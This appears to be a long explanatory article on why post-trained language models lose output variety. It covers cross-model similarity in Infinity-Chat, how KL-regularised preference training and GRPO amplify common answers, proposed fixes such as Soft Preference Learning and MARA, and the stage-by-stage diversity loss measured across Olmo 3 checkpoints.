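Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 user requests to GPT-4 that allow more than one good answer, such as a joke about electric vehicles or ideas for a thesis. For the main comparison, 25 models answered 100 of these requests 50 times each. The average similarity between a model's 50 answers to one request, computed from sentence embeddings, exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

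Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both advertised a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models wrote identical mottos for a page about success and wealth, though both belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family.

Answers to the same prompt have a similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, so a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it sounds. The least similar pairs of models also score about 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of same-prompt answer pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8. However, the same-prompt pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity.

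For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models and found that they came from about 8 models on average. That number would be 1 if each model's answers were completely distinctive, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The models therefore overlap considerably but still differ.

The best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. The researchers plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw a large cluster about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Two dimensions leave out most of the variation between answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues found no such pair of clusters in 2,150 answers from 43 models that the original team had shared with them. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of those answers and weaving in 3.3 percent. The river metaphor does dominate, but time is a favourable example, because it was among the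 topics with the least varied metaphors when Schaeffer and colleagues tested twelve.

In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), co-author Yulia Tsvetkov warns that convergence could lead to "shared blind spots and correlated errors". That may be true, but similar metaphors from different models are weak evidence for it, because using the same metaphor, such as a river, isn't an error.

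### What 25 raters per response reveal

Preference datasets often have only a few raters per item, which makes it hard to distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that people either love or hate. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for each of 750 responses, and 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of responses.

The Infinity-Chat researchers compared the average human rating of each response with the scores from six reward models and from judge models such as GPT-4o. The average correlation was 0.33 for the reward models and 0.31 for the judges. At a correlation of 0.33, a reward model's scores account for only about 11 percent of the variation in how people ranked the responses.

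The correlations were lower still when the researchers removed responses with unusually high or low ratings, leaving 598 of more similar quality:

| | All 750 responses | 598 responses of similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six reward models | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Best reward model (from Tülu 3) | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o as judge of overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models agree less with people when responses are close in quality, but most of the drop in correlation may come from how the responses were selected. A correlation falls whenever the range of ratings narrows, even if the scorer's errors stay the same size. If the ratings follow a bell curve, removing the extremes in this way cuts their standard deviation by about 31 percent. That alone would lower a correlation of 0.46 to about 0.34, and one of 0.33 to about 0.23.

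The evidence on disputed responses is mixed. When the researchers selected the 30 responses with the most evenly spread ratings, the reward models' average correlation dropped to −0.07. When they instead selected the 30 for which the fewest raters chose the most common rating, the correlation was 0.38, higher than for the full set. With so few responses, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.3.

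The votes on pairs are somewhat better evidence. The Tülu 3 reward model's correlation with people's preferences was 0.40 on all 500 pairs but 0.17 on the 325 most disputed. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.24 to 0.03. Some of this decline is again to be expected, because the most disputed pairs exclude those with a clear winner.

A reward model that agreed more closely with average ratings still wouldn't protect minority tastes. If all 25 raters give one response a 3, its average is 3. If twelve give another response a 5, twelve give it a 1 and one gives it a 3, its average is also 3. A reward model that predicted average ratings perfectly would give both responses the same score.

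### How a 60 percent preference becomes 98 percent of answers

Suppose that 60 percent of raters prefer the glacier metaphor and 40 percent prefer the river, and that the reference model is equally likely to produce either. As in the earlier example of lists, training on a reward fitted to their votes multiplies the glacier's odds by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β):

| β | Odds of a glacier | Share of answers with a glacier |
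|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two responses. If a share p of raters prefers a response, its probability after training is proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β), which gives the same odds as the table. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, a response that 80 percent of raters prefer makes up 99.9999 percent of the model's output when β is 0.1.

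This doesn't require a typicality bias, and the winning response doesn't have to be typical. If the reference model had chosen the river 90 percent of the time and the glacier 10 percent, the same votes at a β of 0.1 would raise the glacier's share to 87 percent.

Replacing votes with marks out of ten doesn't prevent the problem either. Suppose each person gives their favourite metaphor 8 and the other 5. The glacier averages 6.8 and the river 6.2. If developers use these averages as rewards and set β to 0.1, the glacier appears in 99.8 percent of answers. The minority loses out because developers combine everyone's scores into one reward and optimize it strongly, whether the scores came from comparisons or from a fixed scale.

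Amplifying the majority can be useful when disagreement comes from mistakes. If 60 percent of raters recognise the correct answer to a factual question, a model that gives that answer 98 percent of the time is better than one that matches the raters and gives it 60 percent of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in one of the datasets they used, and that much of this is probably noise. A single vote doesn't show whether the rater made a mistake or has different tastes.

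### Controlling variety separately

The KL penalty encourages the model to spread its probability over many responses and discourages responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. Developers normally control both effects with β, so they can't strengthen one without strengthening the other.

Slocum and colleagues give each effect its own weight in a method called Soft Preference Learning. The weight for variety is α, and β now applies only to the reference model's probabilities. After training, a response's probability is proportional to

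π_ref^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

When α equals β, this is ordinary preference training. When α is 1 and the reference model is indifferent, the glacier appears 60 percent of the time and the river 40 percent, matching the raters' split.

However, the researchers found that quality declined when α was high. This is probably partly because training with α at 1 and β at 0.1 raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 0.1. A garbled sentence that was a million times less probable than a good one under the reference model becomes only about four times less probable, unless the reward also counts against it. The researchers got the best results with α between β and 1.

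They tested the method on versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and compared it with DPO. People usually get more variety from a trained model by raising its temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. At a temperature of 1.4, the DPO model's two-sentence stories about a doctor contained strings of nonsense. Soft Preference Learning varied the doctor's name and family with much less damage to the prose. The researchers paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures, and in all nine combinations their method offered a better trade-off than raising the temperature.

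More variety also helped the model solve hard mathematics problems when it could try many times. On the hardest problems in a school-level set, with 128 attempts at each, the new method beat ordinary DPO by 10 percent. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where one reliable approach is usually enough.

Soft Preference Learning still uses one reward for everyone. It keeps more of the responses that raters disagreed about, but it can't distinguish a response that lost votes because of an error from one that lost votes because fewer people like that kind of response.

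### Training on several rewards

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping several reward functions instead of merging them into one. The model writes a set of responses to each prompt, and every reward function scores each response. Training maximises the weighted average of the highest scores from each function, so a set earns more if it contains a response that suits each group of people.

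Suppose 60 percent of readers like only glaciers and 40 percent like only rivers, and each group's reward is 1 for its favourite and 0 otherwise. With sets of two responses, a model that always writes about glaciers earns 0.6. A model that chooses a glacier with probability g earns an average of

0.6 × (1 − (1 − g)²) + 0.4 × (1 − g²)

This is highest, at 0.76, when g is 0.6, so the best policy writes about glaciers 60 percent of the time. With a single averaged reward and no KL penalty, the best policy would always write about them.

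The size of the set determines how much influence small groups have. The next table applies the researchers' formula to three groups that make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of readers and each like only one metaphor:

| | Largest group's favourite | Middle group's favourite | Smallest group's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One averaged reward, no KL penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Several rewards, sets of two | 67% | 33% | 0% |
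| Several rewards, sets of four | 51% | 38% | 11% |

Sets of two eliminate the smallest group's favourite. Larger sets move the model toward equal shares for all three, regardless of the groups' sizes. The developer's choice of set size therefore also determines how much weight a minority's preferences get.

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with four rewards, each for correct answers of a different length. The model produced answers of all four lengths and solved as many problems as a model with ordinary training, whose answers mostly ran from 400 to 1,600 characters. In another experiment, eight judges assessed each answer, but only some had the right solution, and the model wasn't told which. The new method handled the judges without the right solution better than ordinary training did.

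The researchers wrote these rewards themselves, but a developer working with human tastes would need to find out which tastes exist and how common each one is. Even Infinity-Chat doesn't provide this, because its 31,250 judgments came from about 2,300 people, and roughly 14 judgments per person is very little evidence of what any one of them likes.

### Did the scorers make the models alike?

Majority amplification could explain why a model repeats itself, but it could explain why different companies' models agree only if their reward models favour the same answers. This is plausible if companies use similar raters or share preference data, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test it. They compared finished models, not versions of one model before and after preference training, and they acknowledge that their study doesn't establish the cause. Models may also give similar answers because they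 learned from much the same text, including text that other models wrote.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found evidence for this rival explanation. For most of the 100 Infinity-Chat requests, the answers from four models in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families had an average similarity above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Later training stages raised the similarity only modestly.

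The researchers also tried to change a model's favourite metaphors. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model didn't adopt the sandwich, and it still compared time to a river in 48 percent of its answers. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to change this. But when they added one example of a metaphor the model already favoured, for time or one of four other topics, that metaphor appeared in 48 to 92 percent of its answers. The preference for rivers seems to have come from pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthened it.

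*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It compared the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 factual questions, with ten answers to each. The base model's answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the assistant's into 3.58. The paper attributes this difference to post-training rather than pretraining. However, it grouped answers by shared word pairs, so two phrasings of one idea could count as different. The assistant had also gone through fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison can't show which of them reduced the variety.

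The two findings are compatible. A base model can favour rivers and still produce many other answers, and post-training can then make rivers more dominant. To find out how much the scorers contribute to the similarity between models, researchers could train copies of one base model on preferences from groups with different tastes, and train different base models on the same preferences. If shared scorers make models alike, the different base models should become more similar, and the copies should become less similar.

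## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Training on verifiable rewards is the cleanest test of whether a fixed standard keeps a model's responses varied, because the reward does not depend on raters' tastes or on other responses.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which training raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt (Pass@1) but lowers its chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts (Pass@k). Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 50 attempts on average, using an unusual method. In 64 attempts, it has a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If training makes that method as rare as one attempt in 1,000, the chance falls to 6 percent, even if the model has become more reliable on easier problems.

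### What the best possible model would do

As in the HelpSteer analysis, training with a KL penalty aims at a model π* that gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward. For two answers A and B, the odds are

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × e^((R_A − R_B)/β)

Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer with probability 0.9, another correct answer with probability 0.09 and a wrong answer with probability 0.01. Both correct answers earn a reward of 1, so the exponential equals 1 and their odds stay at ten to one, whatever β is. As β shrinks, the probability of the wrong answer approaches 0 and those of the correct answers approach 0.909 and 0.091. If the reward also had a typicality bias, the gap between the correct answers would widen.

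A small difference in reward produces a much larger difference in how often the model gives each answer. If two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more, a β of 0.01 multiplies its odds against the other by e^10, or about 22,000. If it was initially ten times rarer, it would still end up about 2,200 times more common. A developer who adds 0.1 to the reward for neat formatting could therefore eliminate nearly every correct answer that is formatted differently.

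GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use both cases to argue that collapse results from meeting the training objective, not from failing to reach it. They add in the final version of the paper that this is true of any training algorithm.

The argument is convincing when rewards differ. When rewards are equal, it depends on a strict definition of diversity, which requires every high-reward answer to have a high probability. By that definition, the ten-to-one split counts as a collapse, even though the reference model already had it and training didn't change it.

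Dymetman (2026) describes the same result more favourably in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. As β approaches zero, the best possible model approaches the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. In Dymetman's example, a base model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 10, 22 and 18 percent and is wrong the other half of the time. Filtering doubles these probabilities to 20, 44 and 36 percent.

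### Paying more for rare correct answers

The odds formula also gives the extra reward that makes the rarer of two good answers as likely as the other, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.09 and a β of 0.01, the extra reward is 0.01 × log(10), or about 0.023. GX-Chen and colleagues used this in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, it finds the answers whose reward reaches a threshold and picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model. It then raises the rewards of the other good answers by the amount from the formula and leaves the rest unchanged.

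The researchers tested MARA by asking a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. In all but one run of ordinary training, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model had favoured. In many runs with MARA, the model gave the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

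The results on creative questions were weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues measured how many distinct ideas another small model, trained on a reward model's scores, gave in ten answers to the same question. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.88 after ordinary training and 4.14 after MARA, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so the differences could be noise. Diversity measured with sentence embeddings fell from 0.220 to 0.192 with ordinary training and to 0.186 with MARA. MARA did increase the variety of word sequences, so it may have changed the wording more than the ideas.

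MARA also slightly helped a model that designs drug molecules. On one task, the model found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules with MARA and 6,569 with the standard method, using the same number of reward evaluations. Broader measures of how much the molecules' structures differed barely changed.

For the creative questions, the researchers had no fixed standard for a good answer, so they set the threshold at an upper percentile of the sampled rewards. An answer's bonus therefore depended partly on how highly the other answers scored.

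### Why training can narrow a model further

The formula can't fully explain the experiment with 1 and 2. Since both numbers earned the same reward, the best possible model would have kept the base model's odds, but nearly every run dropped one number entirely. A few dropped the number the base model favoured.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the cause in how training raises the average reward. In their simplified model, each possible answer has its own adjustable score, and training changes the scores in whichever direction raises the average reward fastest. The odds between answers A and B then change at the rate

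d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the model's average reward. Because p multiplies a, the more common of two answers with equal rewards gets a bigger boost.

Suppose a model gives a common correct answer 30 percent of the time, a rare correct answer 10 percent of the time and a wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Its average reward is 0.4, so a is 0.6 for both correct answers. The common one's term in the equation is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the rare one's is 0.06. Following the equation from there gives:

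| Share of answers that are correct | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 |
| 70% | 58% | 12% | 4.6 to 1 |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 24 to 1 |

The rare answer's probability rises a little at first, while the probability of wrong answers is still falling, and then drops as probability shifts to the common answer. If the odds had stayed at three to one in favor of the common answer, the rare answer would have reached about 25 percent.

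Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call this collapse inevitable. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because a correct answer then scores barely above the average. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that a model that gives only correct answers earns the maximum reward, however it divides its probability among them. With a KL penalty, the odds should settle at the values in the earlier formula. Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds with the penalty as long as the objective is still the expected reward, but adding the penalty changes the objective.

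In practice, the penalty may be missing or may not be enough. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues kept a penalty in their tests on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have many valid answers. One task is to reconstruct a three-dimensional structure from its top view. After ordinary training, the model's samples still covered only 31.6 percent of the valid structures.

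Dymetman argues that the penalty can fail because a real model can't match the filtered base model exactly, so training selects among imperfect versions of it. In his earlier example, one such version keeps nearly the ideal mix of the three correct answers but is wrong 7 percent of the time. Another is wrong only 2 percent of the time but gives the same correct answer 88 percent of the time. At any β below about 0.06, the second version scores higher, because its five extra points of accuracy outweigh its larger penalty.

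Li and colleagues and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL, the usual form of the penalty. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's answers, so an answer the model has stopped giving adds almost nothing to the penalty. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and heavily penalises the loss of any of them.

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this, because under either penalty the best possible model keeps the original odds between equally rewarded answers. The choice of penalty matters more when rewards differ. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at a β of 0.01 their formula for forward KL gives odds of about 20 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 under reverse KL. Even when rewards are equal, forward KL may help keep rare answers from vanishing during training, because it penalizes the model for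 making its earlier answers less likely. Li and colleagues report that penalties of this kind improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k on mathematics and database queries.

### How GRPO turns a score into a comparison

A developer can start with a fixed standard and still train the model on a comparison. The most common algorithm for verifiable rewards does this. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024 to save computation. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect for a prompt. GRPO instead has the model answer the prompt several times and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. The training signal for each answer, called its advantage, is

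A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that these values depend on how the developer computes the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that calculation would give +1.62 and −0.54.

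A correct answer's advantage depends on how many others in the group are correct:

| Correct answers in a group of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The checker's verdict is criterion-referenced, but the advantage computed from it is norm-referenced. With right-or-wrong rewards, norm-referencing changes only the size of the signal, since a correct answer never gets a negative advantage and a wrong one never gets a positive one. The last row shows that the model learns nothing from a prompt once every answer is correct, just as a question that every candidate answers correctly drops out of a test meant to rank candidates. Lambert adds that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers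 are correct or nearly all are wrong. For example, the division triples the advantages when one answer in eight is correct but only doubles them when four are.

Graded scores lose more information. Suppose a judge uses a rubric to give four answers partial credit, scoring them 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 out of 1. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Four answers that score 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 get the same advantages. If 0.5 is the lowest acceptable score, every answer in the first group fails and every answer in the second passes, but the model receives the same training signal from both because the advantages reflect only how each score compares with the others in its group.

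Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, point out that GRPO can therefore reward a wrong answer for being less wrong than the others, especially early in training or on hard problems. Their method compares each answer's score with the group mean or a fixed threshold for correctness, whichever is higher. With a threshold of 0.5, all four answers in the first group get negative signals, from −0.3 to −0.1 before any division by the standard deviation. In the second group, the mean of 0.9 is above the threshold, so each answer is still compared with the mean. New Zealand's Scholarship examination combines the two kinds of scoring similarly.

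Garg and colleagues trained models to judge solutions to mathematics and coding problems. With their method, models trained on coding did better on mathematics than GRPO-trained ones, and models trained on mathematics did better on coding. Choosing the threshold still takes judgement. They suggest basing it partly on the rewards the model typically earns on problems of medium difficulty, much as some Angoff panels consult real candidates' results.

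### Above the mean, but toward common answers

GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average but doesn't pull answers toward that average. In the group that scores from 0.2 to 0.4, the two average answers get no reinforcement, while the best one gets the most. As the model improves, the group's average rises, so an answer that used to have a positive advantage may have a negative one.

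Training still reinforces common correct answers more than rare ones, because the model produces them more often. Suppose a group of eight answers contains four correct ones, three that use a common method and one that uses a rare method. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1, so the common method gets three times as much reinforcement as the rare one.

Lochab and colleagues show how this gap can grow. In their analysis, the expected change in the log odds between two correct methods is proportional to the difference between their probabilities. The more common method therefore gains on the other and appears even more often in the next group. A method that the model uses 1 percent of the time has an 8 percent chance of appearing in a group of eight. In the remaining 92 percent of groups, it gets no reinforcement and loses probability whenever training reinforces another method.

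The method that becomes common during training doesn't have to be typical of human writing, or even of the base model. In one of the researchers' simulations, several correct answers started out equally likely, and GRPO amplified whichever happened to appear most often in the early samples until the model settled on it.

The comparison with the group mean doesn't cause this either. Subtracting the mean makes training steadier from one group to the next, but the average direction of the updates for a given prompt is the same as if every correct answer simply earned 1. Sinha and colleagues derived their result from the average reward, without sampling groups.

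Sampling may not be the only cause. In real language models, unlike in these simulations, answers share words and internal computations, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO rarely reinforced improbable correct answers, but attributed this to the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers) rather than to GRPO's objective.

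### Correcting for popularity

If popularity gives an answer an unfair advantage, a developer can offset it by dividing each reward by the answer's share of its group, as Sinha and colleagues do before applying GRPO. A correct answer that appears six times in eight then earns 1.33 each time, and one that appears once earns 8, so both earn a total of 8 across the group.

On HypoSpace, this greatly increased the share of valid answers that the model could find:

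| Task | Ordinary GRPO | With rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit the observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains depend on the settings. On the causal task, the researchers tried 15 combinations of group size and values of a limit on how far rewards could be scaled up, and the 43.9 percent in the table was the best result. With groups of four, the method recovered 17.6 percent, barely more than ordinary GRPO, and larger groups didn't reliably help.

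Lochab and colleagues keep the total reinforcement for correct answers the same but give less probable ones a larger share. Suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers, and the model is nine times as likely to produce one as the other. Ordinary GRPO gives each +1.73. Their method, at a medium setting, gives the more probable answer +1.04 and the other +2.42.

The researchers trained three models without a KL penalty and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. These are the averages:

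| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, new method | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, while Pass@1 barely changed for the two larger models and fell by 2 points for the smallest. The largest gain that Lochab and colleagues highlight, 10 points on the 2024 AIME competition, amounts to only three of the competition's 30 problems. The equations in the model's correct solutions are better evidence that it kept different methods. On average, the share of equations that were unique to one solution rose from 0.182 to 0.215.

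To preserve variety, these corrections supplement a fixed standard with a comparison between answers, making each answer's reward depend partly on how common it is. They work best when a checker can reject wrong answers, since otherwise a bonus for rarity would also reward nonsense. Dividing by frequency also requires a way to decide when two answers count as the same. That is easy for the numbers 1 and 2, but much harder for two stories with different words and the same plot.

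## Tracing lost variety through the training of Olmo 3

Comparing a finished assistant with its base model can show that variety fell, but not which stage of training reduced it. Researchers can compare the stages in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage, along with the training data. Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras measured how varied the outputs of 13 of these checkpoints were in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026).

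### Three lines of training

The 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, are a base model and three lines of models descended from it. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked solutions from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference training with DPO came next, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

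Models in the Instruct line answer directly. They went through the same stages, but their fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without fine-tuning or preference training.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times, and most tasks had 500 prompts. The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. The researchers measured semantic diversity with sentence embeddings. For Think, they compared only the final answers, without the written reasoning.

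These are the average changes at each stage, as percentages of the base model's diversity:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

### Most of the loss came before any scoring

These results are evidence against preference scoring as the only cause of the loss of variety. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't involve scoring the model's own responses, yet all of Think's net loss and more than half of Instruct's were already present after that stage.

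Preference training reduced variety more when there was more of it left. It removed 23 of the 62 points remaining in Instruct, or 37 percent, but only about a tenth of what remained in Think.

Scoring may also have contributed indirectly, through the models that wrote the examples. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human preferences. A model that imitates answers from R1 or GPT-4 can inherit any narrowness that scoring produced in them. The Olmo 3 results therefore show that a model can lose most of its variety without anyone scoring its own responses, but they don't rule out that scoring played a part.

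RL-Zero's 93 percent should be interpreted with similar caution. Reinforcement learning left the model's variety almost intact, but it also changed the model much less, so it had little opportunity to reduce that variety. The RL-Zero models solved 50 to 61 percent of grade-school mathematics problems on one attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think.

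### Separating the examples from the method

Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity. Instruct's fine-tuning reduced the loss to 38 percent, although it used the same method as the round that had caused the loss.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the broader sources of Instruct's examples. That is plausible, but those examples also differed from Think's in other ways, such as leaving out written reasoning. After fine-tuning, Instruct was more varied than Think on 12 tasks, but about equal on one and less varied on two.

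The study can't fully separate the effects of data and training method, because no two of its checkpoints differ in only one of the two. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) comes closer to separating them. It compared models fine-tuned on similar worked solutions with models fine-tuned on diverse ones, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. On 3,822 automatically generated problems, the models that had seen diverse solutions gave correct answers with more varied wording, though this doesn't prove that their reasoning was also more varied.

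Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) give further evidence in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that fine-tuning itself can make a model's output less varied. They had a language model label stories by attributes such as genre, location and the main character's name, then measured how varied the labels were. The more closely a model fitted its fine-tuning examples, the less varied its stories became, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

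Changing what the model learned from the examples prevented most of this loss. During pretraining, the model saw notes on each document's topic and other content before the document. During fine-tuning, it learned to write a response that matched such notes, but not which notes to choose. The finished model first wrote its own notes and then a response. On the story test, this method closed about 85 percent of the gap between a fine-tuned model with 2.5 billion parameters and its base model. Ordinary fine-tuning apparently teaches a model what to write about as well as how to write it.

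### Evidence from other models

The study covers only one size of one model family, Olmo 3, and larger models may lose more variety. Springer and colleagues compared released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger assistants wrote less varied ones. Those assistants had also gone through preference training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

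Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, tested the older OLMo-2-7B with a different measure. They gave a base model several responses to a prompt and checked how well it could predict the next one, since varied responses are harder to predict. They also adjusted for coherence so that random text wouldn't count as varied. Diversity fell after fine-tuning, then further after DPO and reinforcement learning in turn.

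An earlier paper, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), attributed the loss of variety to reinforcement learning from human preferences. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. After reinforcement learning, its summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after fine-tuning alone, though a measure of logical disagreement showed no meaningful difference. Increasing the KL penalty worsened performance and reduced diversity further.

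Kirk and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning but not with the base model, so they couldn't measure how much variety fine-tuning had already removed. Their summarisation model may have had so much variety left to lose because it learned from about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries, written by many different people. In a second task, following instructions, the fine-tuning examples came from a single OpenAI model, and the researchers saw no meaningful difference in diversity between the two stages. They suspected that their measures worked poorly on long answers, but fine-tuning on one model's answers may also have left little variety for reinforcement learning to remove.

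Their study also suggests that a reward model's effect depends on how developers use it. Using the same reward model only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model left summaries of different posts about as varied as before, or more so, in wording and meaning. Reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores reduced that variety slightly.

### Fine-tuning can leave too much variety

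If fine-tuning pulls a model toward its examples, it should be able to increase variety as well as reduce it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models with the people they were meant to imitate. They measured the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. They then divided the model's figure by the human one. The ratio is above 1 if the model repeats itself too much and below 1 if its answers are too varied.

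Here is an invented example with three metaphors for time:

| | River | Pickpocket | Glacier | Chance of a match | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 | 1 |
| Narrow model | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.67 | 1.75 |
| Over-diverse model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.88 |

If people give an answer with probability p and the model gives it with probability q, the gap between the two chances of a match is

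Σq² − Σp² = Σ(q − p)² + 2Σp(q − p)

The first term on the right is never negative, so errors of any kind push a model toward repetition. The second term is negative when the model gives too little probability to common answers, and it can outweigh the first. For the over-diverse model in the table, the terms are 0.047 and −0.093. The researchers also prove that the gap shrinks to zero as a model's probabilities approach the human ones.

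They fine-tuned four small assistants on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the four started too repetitive, with typical ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. With fewer examples, the model that had started closest to human variety became much more repetitive before it recovered, with a ratio of 2.22 on one survey.

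On programming problems, the two Qwen models started out more varied than human programmers and the two Gemma models less varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level.

Springer and colleagues found that more examples reduced variety, while Skobelev and colleagues found that more examples brought it to the human level. The findings are compatible, because in both cases the model moved toward the variety of its examples. However, surveys with listed options are an easy case, and a developer would need far more examples to show a model the full range of stories people might write.

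### Better stories with less variety

The conflict between quality and variety is clearest in stories. On WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas, Think and Instruct both lost about 63 percent of the base model's semantic diversity. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different stories among 16, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Yet GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, chose Think's and Instruct's stories each over the base model's in 97.3 percent of comparisons.

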